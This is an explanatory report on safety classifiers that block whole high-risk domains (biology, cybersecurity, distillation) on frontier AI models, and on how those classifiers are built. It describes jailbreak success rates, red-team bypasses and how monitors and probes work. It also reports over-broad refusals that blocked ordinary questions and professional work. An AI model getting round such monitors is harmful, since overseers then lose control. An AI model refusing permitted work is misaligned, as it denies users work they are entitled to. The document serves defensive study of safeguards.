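# Classifiers that block whole high-risk domains, and how far their protection reaches into neighbouring domains

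## What a domain block is and why developers use one

On 9 June 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable large language model it had offered to the general public. The public could use very little of the model's ability in biology, because an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered most questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic explained in its launch post that it had chosen to release the model early rather than wait for well-fitted safeguards. In a later post, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company confirmed that it had intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch, and announced a narrower block.

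Fable 5 was able to answer. Anthropic gave the same model, under the name Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of vetted partners with some of the safeguards removed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document released at launch, the two products share the same weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. They differ in their classifiers. A classifier is an AI system, separate from the main model and usually smaller, that sorts text into categories. When Fable 5's classifiers detect text in a blocked category, they stop the main model from responding.

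A domain block is a classifier-based safeguard that stops a model from answering most or all requests in a field, whatever purpose the user states. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. Domain blocks mainly cover biology, chemistry and offensive cybersecurity (breaking into computer systems rather than defending them).

The model's public release depended on the block. Anthropic had at first judged the model too dangerous to release, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* ("Mythos-class" is the company's name for its most capable tier). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company released it publicly less than three months after it had held that no existing safeguard was sufficient.

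### Refusal training and its limits

Even without a classifier, a model has some training in refusing dangerous requests. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of it, and in doing so picks up chemistry, biology and programming, including the hazardous parts. The developer then trains it further to behave as an assistant. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's replies, and training adjusts the model towards the kind they rated highly. If raters consistently score refusals above instructions for making a nerve agent, the model learns to refuse.

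The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review with an advisory panel from 30 countries, describes the weak points of this method. Human ratings can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete, and developers find it hard to specify the behaviour they want precisely enough to cover all real uses. Refusal training also leaves the hazardous knowledge in place. It changes only how the model responds, so the model may still answer a request that differs enough from the ones in training. A way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak.

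Developers respond with adversarial training, writing their own attacks and training the model to resist them. Attackers then write new ones. Bengio and colleagues report that by late 2025 sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. The figure comes from developers' own published results on one family of attacks, and it had been falling slowly.

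A developer could instead remove the hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. The same review finds this promising for complex harms such as weapons development. But the datasets are so large that developers can't be sure they have removed everything. Removal also hurts legitimate users, because the coding ability that would help an attacker is one customers pay for. It would also prevent a developer from giving the full ability to vetted people, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

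### What a separate classifier adds

A classifier checks whether a piece of text breaks a set of written rules, known as the classifier constitution. Even if an attacker persuades the main model to comply, the exchange also has to pass the classifier. The developer can also revise the rules and retrain the classifier without changing the main model.

Anthropic tested an early version of its classifiers by running 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts against a 2024 Claude model, with and without the classifiers (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). Without them, 86% of the prompts succeeded, so the model's own refusal training stopped only 14%. With them, 4.4% succeeded. Anthropic generated the prompts itself and included many of the most effective attacks then in circulation, so the result is better evidence about known attacks than about new ones people might invent.

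Developers stack safeguards because one layer may hold where another fails, an approach they call defence-in-depth. How much a second layer adds depends on whether the two fail on different inputs. Many of these classifiers are themselves language models, and some of what confuses one language model will confuse another, so it would be a mistake to multiply their failure rates as if they were independent. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), who built a later version at Anthropic, write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that no defence is perfectly robust and that adversaries typically develop new attacks against defences that used to work. For Fable 5, Anthropic considers it likely impossible to prevent every serious jailbreak, so it aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

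Developers rely on red-teaming to find out how much time and effort it takes to get past a domain block. Red-teaming means making authorised attempts to break a safeguard to find its weaknesses.

### Uplift, and why some jailbreaks matter more

These safeguards are meant to prevent uplift, which is the help a model gives beyond what a person could get from other available tools. A home cook gets no uplift from an app that gives the boiling point of water, but gets a good deal from having a professional chef at the stove for a week. A jailbreak that extracts a fact from a textbook may embarrass the developer, but it gives the attacker nothing they couldn't find in a library.

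*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the early system, describes what a model would have to provide to give a non-expert significant uplift towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Its answers would have to be reliable, because a non-expert cannot check the science. It would have to help with the vast majority of the separate questions involved, since such projects have many steps. And its help would have to be detailed, correct and specific, because general knowledge is not enough to carry out a laboratory procedure.

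Developers worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single jailbreak that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Sharma and colleagues reserve the term for a method that reliably gets past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a field and draws out highly detailed answers. Such a method in effect turns the guarded model into an unguarded one. An attacker whose jailbreak works for only one task has to find another for the next.

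A safeguard can let some harmful answers through and still stop a novice attacker, as long as those answers are too incomplete to act on. A fairly narrow filter might be enough.

### From filtering harmful requests to blocking a field

Anthropic ran a narrow filter of this kind for some time, covering a small set of requests related to biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. A filter for harmful requests tries to separate dangerous requests from similar harmless ones. In Anthropic's example, the rules allow a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas.

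A filter like that affects very little ordinary use. The one that Cunningham and colleagues built for requests about weapons flagged 0.05% of production traffic. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a session can hold many requests and the Fable 5 figure also includes cybersecurity and some other subjects. Averages over all users also understate the effect on the people most affected, since a working biologist would have triggered the block constantly, while someone planning a holiday rarely will.

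A classifier produces a false positive when it blocks a request it is not meant to block, and a false negative when it misses one it is meant to block. Making a given classifier stricter produces fewer false negatives but more false positives, some of which can look absurd. In July 2026, after Fable 5 returned from a suspension, users complained that questions about mitochondria or about how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly had set off its safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026). Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of probably benign requests, called a safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it still counts these blocks as false positives.

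Developers have reason to block a whole field when its harmful and harmless requests look too similar for training to remove most of both errors, as they do in much of biology. Knowledge or work that serves both legitimate and harmful ends is called dual use, and Anthropic gives two medical examples. Making a live vaccine requires scientists to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A drug company and a poisoner could ask for help with work like this in identical words, and a classifier that reads only the conversation could not tell them apart. Anthropic also expects sophisticated actors to present dangerous tasks as ordinary research, so a filter that depends on signs of harmful intent will miss the people who are most careful to hide it. Cybersecurity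 has the same problem, because a defender and an intruder may both want to know whether a program has a flaw.

Dual use is an old problem, however, and before Fable 5 Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow selection of requests related to biological weapons. Anthropic says it is no longer certain that this is enough, because it has become concerned about well-resourced groups who want help with highly risky biological research, and because the models have become better at real scientific tasks.

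The case for a narrow filter is weaker when the concern is well-resourced groups. A team with its own scientists can check answers, so it can tolerate unreliable ones. It needs help only with the steps it cannot do itself, and its questions about those steps are likely to be research questions that don't mention a weapon. Even a few good answers may be useful to such a team. Preventing universal jailbreaks is still useful, but it no longer covers the whole threat.

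The evidence about the models' scientific ability comes mainly from Anthropic's own tests of the unblocked model, and it is suggestive rather than conclusive. In one test, six biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours over two days to design a way to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered fungus. The three teams whose biologist was not an expert in plant disease did better overall than the three whose biologist was. Graders estimated that a pair's output would normally take 40 to 95 working days. However, six teams is a very small sample, and the result depends on the graders' judgement.

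In another test, models had to predict whether altered versions of a virus's shell would assemble properly. Gene therapies use this simple virus as a delivery vehicle. In its launch post, Anthropic cites the result as a sign of danger because its newest models beat a specialised protein model by reasoning alone. The result is less striking because, according to the system card, every Claude model from Sonnet 4.6 onward also beat that baseline, including Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 differed in that its performance held steady when testers supplied potentially misleading training data, which made several older models worse. At launch, blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, so the block withheld only the capability that Mythos 5 had beyond Opus 4.8. By August 2026 they went to Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as still less capable in biology than Fable 5.

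Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, which is the ability to replace the scarce experts such a project would otherwise have to recruit. It said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and that the unguarded model could still "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Its testers also found that the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought new, and that it tended to go along with flawed plans. Nobody had tested in a laboratory whether its biological designs would work. The case for blocking nearly all of biology is therefore precautionary. The company could not show that the model's help was harmless, and the worst outcome would be catastrophic.

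Anthropic also had a more practical reason for blocking broadly. Training a classifier to make fine distinctions takes repeated rounds of writing rules, generating examples and testing, and Anthropic says that waiting for a better one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The broad block let it offer the model for everything else in the meantime. The company has an obvious commercial interest in releasing early, and a critic could fairly say that biologists lost out because of its timetable. The company replies that holding the model back would have given biologists nothing sooner and would have kept it from everyone else too.

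### Where the block stops

Outside the blocked subjects, Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5, which is the purpose of blocking by field. An attacker can therefore use the model's full ability on any task that the classifiers do not cover. A neighbouring domain is a field or kind of task close to the blocked one that the classifier does not cover or covers less strictly.

Scientific projects seldom stay within one field. The specialists who red-teamed the unblocked model on biology said it gave strong help with procurement and documentation as well as with the science. A classifier trained to recognise biology might not flag those other tasks, so a block could stop every request in its own field and still leave an attacker better equipped. But the help available outside the field may be little more than a search engine would give, in which case leaving it unblocked sacrifices almost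 no protection. Whether a domain block stops the harm depends on how much of the uplift lies inside the blocked field and how much in the fields around it.

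## Deciding which requests to block

A developer decides what a domain block covers before training, by writing the classifier's constitution. The constitution sorts content into categories with examples of each, and the developer then generates training data from it. Even a classifier that learned the rules perfectly would miss a dangerous task that the developer had put in an allowed category.

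Which requests a developer blocks depends on the harm it fears. For the weapons classifiers it introduced in 2025, Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists about how people with an undergraduate science degree might use a model to make a weapon. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a model would help mostly through repeated conversations over a long period. Anthropic therefore did not design the classifiers to block single common facts, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent, although in practice they often do.

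### The four cybersecurity categories

Anthropic published its cybersecurity rules when it restored access to Fable 5 in July 2026. It sorts requests into four categories, from the most clearly dangerous to the most clearly harmless.

Prohibited use includes ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay), other malware, and sabotage of physical systems such as power grids or medical devices. Anthropic intends the classifiers to block every request for help with these.

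High-risk dual use covers routine tasks for security professionals that look the same as an attack. In penetration testing, for example, a company has specialists break into its own systems and report how they did it. The category also includes writing exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to gain access or control, and assessing the security of payment networks. Fable 5 also blocks these requests.

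Low-risk dual use tends to help defenders more than attackers. It includes scanning systems open to the internet, researching the dark web, and looking for flaws that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests, but it blocks "a large fraction" of them as part of the safety margin.

Anthropic does not intend the classifiers to block benign uses, which include writing secure code, fixing a flaw that someone has already identified, analysing logs and asking about historical vulnerabilities.

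Some very similar tasks fall into different categories. Taking malware apart to see how it works is benign, but debugging malware is prohibited. Deceptive emails that deliver malware are also prohibited, but the cybersecurity classifiers do not cover scams that use no malware.

Anthropic lists several other activities that overlap with cybersecurity but are out of scope:

- fraud and scams, including tricking people without any malware;
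- modifying video games and cheating in them;
- web scraping (collecting data from websites automatically), solving the puzzles that keep bots out, and automated purchasing;
- general financial and cryptocurrency crime, including theft from digital wallets.

Separate classifiers block some of the out-of-scope items, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful. "Out of scope" therefore means only that the cybersecurity classifiers are not supposed to react. A person judging the whole system has to check what else, if anything, covers each item.

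The published list describes what Anthropic intends, but the classifiers do not always match it. SC Media collected complaints from security researchers after the June launch. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM wrote that Fable 5 "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", including reading a blog post. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, said that just asking for secure code triggered a block. The July rules classify both news and secure coding as benign.

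### The biology categories

The biology scheme that Anthropic described in August 2026 also has four bands: clearly harmful, dual-use, probably benign and clearly benign. Fable 5 blocks the first two. The safety margin falls within the probably benign band, and the August revision unblocked many requests in that band.

Anthropic gives virology, toxicology and molecular design as examples of dual-use work. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* adds drug design. Anthropic allows questions about symptoms and laboratory results, biology in an educational setting, and more of the clinical work that healthcare professionals do.

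In cybersecurity, Anthropic divides dual-use work by risk and allows some of it. In biology, it treats dual-use work as a single category and aims to block it, so Anthropic says Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. In November 2026, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 still blocked most biology research tasks.

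The public rules for biology are also less specific. Anthropic names dozens of individual tasks for cybersecurity but mostly whole fields for biology. One likely reason is that a detailed list of the riskiest biology tasks would itself help someone planning an attack. In 2025 Anthropic withheld the details of the weapons scenarios it had prioritised, to avoid making attempts at misuse more likely. Without a detailed list, outsiders can't check whether the rules block the right requests, and a biologist can't tell in advance which requests will go through.

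### Three questions behind the lines

Anthropic's reasons for these categories come down to three questions.

**Do attackers gain more than defenders?** The answer explains most of the prohibited category. Ransomware, for example, is very useful to a criminal and almost useless to a hospital's security team. But Anthropic also prohibits some techniques that it says defenders regularly use, such as evading detection software or copying data out of a network, because they could do so much harm and appear so often in real attacks.

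The difference between a good use and a bad one can lie in context that the classifier cannot check. A penetration tester, unlike an intruder, has the owner's permission to break into a network, but anyone can claim to have that permission. Anthropic therefore blocks high-risk dual use for everyone until it has better ways of limiting access to people it trusts.

A verification scheme collects context that is missing from the conversation. Under the scheme described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as it stood in late 2026, organisations prove their identity and explain their security work. In-house teams that want to carry out penetration tests must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Approved teams can then use Claude for penetration testing and exploit development.

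Anthropic still prohibits some activities for everyone, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and physical damage. These are mostly outcomes, whereas the July list of prohibited uses also includes techniques. In July, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, approval lifted blocks only on high-risk dual use. The later programme lets approved teams develop offensive tools and lets a small group research "the highest-severity techniques". This suggests that Anthropic now lets verified users do some work it had previously prohibited for everyone, although its list of forbidden activities gives only examples.

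**Can other available tools already do the job?** Anthropic treats searching for software flaws as high-risk when other widely available models cannot easily find those flaws, and as low-risk when other models or tools can find them. If an attacker can get the same result elsewhere, a block barely slows the attack and deprives defenders of a useful tool.

Security researchers have long held that finding flaws and reporting them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, and the US government agrees. But attackers sometimes build exploits from public reports, or from the repair itself, which shows them where the flaw was. For that reason, Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits even where it allows searching for flaws.

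### Why the line moves as other models improve

A model's uplift depends on what else is available, so it can change even when the model does not. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw that came to light in December 2021 in a widely used logging tool. If a user had tricked a model into finding it that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the gain to an attacker would have been large. Today the gain would be zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

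Anthropic wrote this example for a draft scale of jailbreak severity it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The same reasoning applies to the scope of a block, since a search that counts as high-risk when a model launches may be low-risk a year later, once ordinary tools can do it. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other models in this way in June 2026, after Amazon researchers had got it to find several flaws despite its safeguards. The company reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws.

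This question is much harder for a classifier to answer than the other two. When a user asks a model to check some code, nobody knows whether the code contains a flaw, let alone how hard it would be for another model to find. The classifier must either predict this from the request and the code, or wait for the model's answer and compare it with a standard that changes over time.

The rules for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, avoid much of this difficulty. According to Anthropic, any user may have the model look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* adds that the model still redirects requests to scan binaries, the compiled form in which companies usually distribute software. A classifier can tell the two apart from the material itself. The distinction probably also separates defenders from attackers fairly well,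 because a company normally has the source code of its own products and an outsider often has only the binary. But it is far from perfect, because many widely used programs have public source code and defenders often need to examine software they bought from someone else.

Anthropic presented the September change as support for defensive work and a way to reduce wrongful blocks, so the change is weak evidence that rival models had caught up. But Opus 5, which Anthropic already offered to the general public, could also search source code, so blocking that task on Fable 5.1 would have withheld only the difference in skill between the two models.

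If companies decide what to block based on what other tools can already do, one company that releases a capable model with weak safeguards gives every other company a reason to loosen its own, and the least careful developer ends up setting the standard. Looser blocks add little risk if attackers could already use the other model and it does the job equally well. The added risk is greater if that model finds a flaw only after many attempts, or only with an expert steering it, because a more reliable model would then still give a novice real help.

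Developers block more requests as models become more capable. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 uses similar biology safeguards to the older Opus 4.8, because it is less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that worry the company most. Its successor, Opus 5.5, is more capable in biology, so Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable 5's. A laboratory that switched from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would have some virology questions blocked that were allowed before.

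### How earlier Claude models differed

Anthropic introduced its narrow filter for biological weapons with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The filter's constitution had three categories: prohibited uses, uses that might be permissible but were relevant to the weapons scenarios, and clearly permissible uses. Anthropic wanted to avoid blanket restrictions that would hinder legitimate research, and it offered exemptions to vetted organisations. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "We're trying to really narrowly target the most pernicious."

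A year later, Anthropic placed almost exactly this kind of blanket restriction on biology in Fable 5. The table compares the intended scope of the classifiers on several models.

| Model | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 (May 2025) | Outside the scope of the new classifiers | A narrow range of help with biological weapons |
| Opus 5 | Exploit generation, penetration testing, scanning of binaries | Safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8 |
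| Opus 5.5 | The same as Opus 5 | Dual-use work such as virology, toxicology and molecular design |
| Fable 5 (June 2026) | All prohibited and high-risk dual use, and a large part of low-risk dual use | Almost everything |
| Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Similar to Opus 5, with a wider safety margin | Dual-use work, with everyday health and education allowed |

Blocking changed more in biology than in cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, Fable 5 and the Opus models block the same core tasks and differ mainly in how many doubtful requests they block around that core. In biology, a virologist who had never asked about weapons could use Opus 4 freely for most work, but would have found Fable 5 almost useless for the same work.

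### Distillation and AI development

Fable 5's classifiers also cover two subjects that have little to do with weapons or hacking. One is distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers to give it some of Claude's abilities. Anthropic says people often do this on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts. It argues that a copied model could reach the public without adequate safeguards, which would make every other block on the original less useful. On the Opus models, the classifiers stop requests for Claude to repeat its internal reasoning word for word, but users can still ask why it did something.

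The other subject is the development of the most advanced large language models. The help page for Fable 5 lists a narrow set of tasks, such as building the infrastructure to train a model across many machines, designing specialised chips, and writing low-level code for unusual chips. At launch, The Decoder counted only three areas under the classifiers: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. The safeguard on AI development was different because users could not see it. A commenter on the forum Hacker News quoted the original system card, in which Anthropic said it would limit the model's effectiveness on these requests without telling the user. Anthropic changed this soon afterwards and now describes a safeguard that passes the request to an Opus model, as the others do.

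In the quoted passage, Anthropic justified this block by saying that recent models could speed up the development of new ones. It added that its terms of service already forbade using Claude to build competing models. The three questions fit this domain badly because it has no obvious attackers and defenders, and an engineer at a rival laboratory may be doing nothing dangerous. A company that feared a race to build more powerful AI would want this block, but so would one that only wanted to hold back its competitors, so readers cannot tell from the block alone which motive mattered more.

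### Sorting six requests

Each request in the table below sounds harmless. The middle column shows how Anthropic's published rules classify it, and the last column shows the result those rules imply for Fable 5.1. The real classifier may behave differently, especially on borderline requests.

| Request | Category | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| A pupil asks how a vaccine prepares the immune system | Clearly benign biology | Answer |
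| A doctor asks what a patient's poison screening shows | Clinical work, close to toxicology | Probably an answer |
| A programmer asks for a repair to a flaw described in a public bulletin | Benign cybersecurity | Answer |
| A programmer asks for undiscovered flaws in their company's source code | High-risk or low-risk, depending on the flaw; allowed since September 2026 | Answer |
| A chemist asks how to make a possible drug bind more tightly to its target | Dual-use biology | Fallback to Opus 5 |
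| A shopkeeper asks for a program that collects prices from rivals' websites | Out of scope | Answer, unless another safeguard applies |

The pupil's question is easy now, though at Fable 5's launch it would probably have set off the block on almost all biology.

Under the published descriptions, the doctor's question is both an allowed use (interpreting a laboratory result) and part of a blocked field (toxicology). The first description fits better, because the doctor wants to understand an existing result and learns nothing new about making or using a poison. A block would be easier to defend if the doctor went on to ask which poisons the screening would miss, because a poisoner would value that information.

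The programmer's repair is plainly benign, but small changes to the task can make it less clearly so. If the programmer also asks for a working program to prove that the flaw is dangerous, the request includes writing an exploit, which Fable 5.1 redirects. Even a request for only the repair might be blocked if the folder contains someone else's attack code, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files.

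The search for undiscovered flaws would have been the hardest request to classify in July 2026, because the rules then depended on whether other models could find the same flaws. The programmer could not know that before asking. The September rules allow everyone to search source code for undiscovered flaws. Fable 5.1 would still redirect an otherwise identical request if the company had only the binary of a product it had bought.

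Blocking by field can stop legitimate work, as the chemist's request shows. Improving how a molecule binds to its target is ordinary work in drug development, but the same skill could help someone design a toxin. To address this, Anthropic has a separate verification programme for the life sciences that lets approved professionals use Mythos 5.1 for this kind of research.

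## Building the classifier

Once the rules are written, a developer has to train a system to apply them. Anthropic has described its method in two papers. Sharma and colleagues built the first version, which the company announced in February 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues published its successor in January 2026. Both teams wanted to block requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Blocking most of biology is a much broader task, but the steps are the same.

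### From rules to examples

A classifier learns from examples with labels, in this case conversations marked harmful or harmless. A developer is unlikely to have many real conversations in which someone tries to make a nerve agent, so Sharma and colleagues had a language model write them. They used a "helpful-only" model, which has learned to be useful but not to refuse, because an ordinary assistant would decline to write the harmful examples. They built the training set as follows:

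1. The model writes requests that cover the categories in the constitution, allowed as well as forbidden.
2. It writes harmful and harmless replies to those requests.
3. Another model removes any examples in which the writer refused after all.
4. The researchers multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The meaning stays the same, so the label does too.
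5. A model writes new attacks around the forbidden requests, some of them very long or spread over several turns.
6. The researchers add a large pool of ordinary harmless conversations, which they collected from outside contractors and not from Anthropic's customers.

The harmless examples in the training data matter as much as the harmful ones, because if every chemistry question came from someone making a weapon, the classifier could score perfectly by flagging all chemistry. The constitution for chemical weapons therefore lists high-school chemistry and common medications as allowed, alongside forbidden tasks such as purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues call the list of permitted categories essential for limiting needless refusals. Lengthening it was one of the main changes they made after their first prototype refused far too many requests.

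They also found that the classifier caught more attacks when they trained it on more data, used more kinds of rewriting, or started from a larger model. Training data is a one-off expense, but a larger classifier costs more to run on every conversation.

Synthetic examples may not match how real users write. Cunningham and colleagues suggest adding data that looks more like real traffic and generating examples at the boundary between allowed and forbidden content.

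### Training it to judge unfinished text

Anthropic built both of its systems by fine-tuning an existing language model, which means training it further for one task. A developer could instead instruct a capable model to act as the classifier. Sharma and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model than the one they fine-tuned, but it stopped fewer attacks, refused more harmless requests and used more computing power. Developers can also fix a weakness in a fine-tuned classifier by adding examples of it to the training data.

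The 2025 system had two classifiers. The input classifier judged the user's request. The researchers wrapped the request in a fixed description of the task and trained the model to predict the verdict as the next piece of text.

The output classifier judged the reply, a harder task because chatbots show a reply as they write it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimated the probability that the complete reply would be harmful. If the estimate passed a set threshold, the system stopped the reply, but the user could still see the text that had already appeared.

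A label describes a whole reply, whereas the classifier has to give a verdict at every token. Sharma and colleagues considered two ways of training for this. They could compare the score at each token with the final label, which made training stable. Or they could use the highest score so far, which matches real use better, because one high score ends the reply for good. But then the classifier learns only from the single highest-scoring token, and training can become unstable. They combined the two:

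prediction = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

The weight ω rose steadily from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training, so the classifier began with the stable method and finished with the realistic one.

The software around the classifier must also act as soon as the classifier flags a reply. In 2024, a red-teamer attacking the first prototype seemed to have broken the system completely, because a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens (roughly a hundred words) after the classifier had flagged the reply. Cunningham and colleagues found further bugs that worked as jailbreaks, and concluded that a developer must test the whole product as well as the classifier.

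### What the classifier reads

A language model receives its input as one long sequence of text, which contains the user's latest message along with any earlier turns, uploaded files, pages returned by a search tool, and notes the product has kept from previous conversations. A harmful request could arrive through any of these, so a classifier that read only the latest message would miss a lot.

Fable 5's classifiers cover files as well as messages, and presumably also search results and memory, which enter the model's input in the same way. People can therefore trigger a block with text they did not write. A student who asks for a summary of farming news might get a page of search results that includes a laboratory study of a crop disease, and the classifier would presumably treat that page as strictly as the student's own words.

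The developer also decides whether the classifier should judge the input, the output or both together. Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer added by replaying a tenth of the requests from their red-teaming programme. With refusal training alone, 14% of the requests succeeded. Adding an input classifier cut that to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. These figures are better for comparing the layers than for judging how safe the system was, since even a model with no refusal training gave harmful answers to only 16% of the requests. This was probably because the red-teamers had reworded many questions until answering them was no longer dangerous.

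### What the first version cost

The prototype that red-teamers attacked in 2024 was strict enough to refuse about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product. For the improved version, Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, extended the list of harmless categories and reset the thresholds. This version cut the success rate of machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

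The classifier raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic noted that the increase was not statistically significant, so the true figure could have been close to zero or noticeably higher. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry.

The 0.38 figure is for a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's constitution, which covered all four kinds of weapon, the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. The wider rules are the most likely reason for the difference.

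The classifiers also added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model. This increase applied to every conversation, including the great majority that had nothing to do with weapons. Cunningham and colleagues considered the extra computing and the added refusals together a real obstacle to commercial use.

### Why one classifier replaced two

In the 2025 design, neither the input classifier nor the output classifier checked the request and the reply together. Further red-teaming showed that this left a gap, because a conversation could be harmful as a whole even when each half looked harmless.

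Whether a sentence is dangerous often depends on the question it answers. "Heat it gently for an hour and keep the lid on" is good advice about a stew, but it could be dangerous as the answer to a different question. A classifier that reads only the sentence cannot distinguish the two cases.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore introduced the exchange classifier, which judges the model's reply together with the conversation that led to it. It scores the request first, then the growing reply every few tokens. It stores its earlier calculations so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation each time. The team did not need a new training method, because the existing input classifier worked well when they let it read the replies too.

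Each design was set to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, so that none could look better just by blocking more. Per attempt, red-teamers found serious bypasses in the new design less than half as often as in the separate classifiers, although the counts were small (two against 13). The new design also cost 50% more to run, because a larger model now read everything, whereas the old output classifier had been a smaller model.

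### The two-stage cascade

Most conversations are far from the blocked subject, so running a large classifier on all of them wastes compute. In a cascade, a small classifier reads every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier.

A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computing power but doesn't cause a refusal, so the developer can make that stage very sensitive. A miss is more serious, because the second stage checks only the exchanges that the first one flags. Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks they had collected in earlier red-teaming.

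The cost of a cascade is:

cost = first stage + (share escalated × second stage)

The second-stage classifier was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The first-stage classifier cost about one third as much to run per exchange and escalated about 10% of exchanges, so the two stages together cost about 43% (0.33 + 0.10) of what it would cost to run the larger classifier on everything.

The first stage accounts for 0.33 of that 0.43, or 77%, which is the share Cunningham and colleagues report. So a developer who wants to save more compute has to reduce the amount the first stage uses. Halving that amount would save about 0.17, whereas halving the number of escalations would save only 0.05.

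The complete system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. The cascade was only part of the reason, since the newer Haiku model and faster software had already made the second-stage classifier about three times cheaper. (The rounded figures don't multiply out exactly: 3 times the cascade's saving of 2.3 is nearly 7.)

### The linear probe

The cheapest first stage uses calculations that the main model has already done. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which researchers call activations. The model needs them to choose the next token and then normally discards them. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight it has learned and adds up the results:

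score = (weights × activations) + constant

A standard function then turns the score into the probability that the text is harmful. A score of zero gives a probability of 50%, a positive score gives a higher one, and a negative score gives a lower one.

According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers first used probes to find out what information a model's internal states contain. Others later turned probes into safety monitors, which often detect a problem earlier and with less computation than a classifier that reads the text.

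For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, some 21,000 times as many.

Training a probe raises the same difficulty as training the output classifier. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph, and one of them later turns to weapons. The paragraph then appears in the training data once with each label, so simple training would teach the probe to give it a 50% chance of being harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by counting some tokens more than others:

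weight of a token = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all tokens

A token with a score of 3 gets about 1,100 times the weight of a token with a score of −4. The harmless opening of a harmful conversation therefore hardly affects training, and the probe can keep scoring it as harmless. In a harmless conversation, a token that gets a high score by mistake receives nearly all the weight, so training heavily penalizes confident false alarms. This suits a monitor that can stop a reply because of one passage.

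The team also averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word could not cause a whole reply to be flagged. In the finished product they use a running average, which requires storing only one number between tokens. Either technique alone improved the probe, and using both worked best.

They then tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used in training. It caught nearly as many attacks as the fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 classifier and more than the smaller classifier from the cascade. A probe that read every layer of the model missed about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that read fewer layers missed more.

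The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did. If it could block replies on its own, scientists wouldn't get answers to those questions. As the first stage of a cascade, it only sends more exchanges for a second check.

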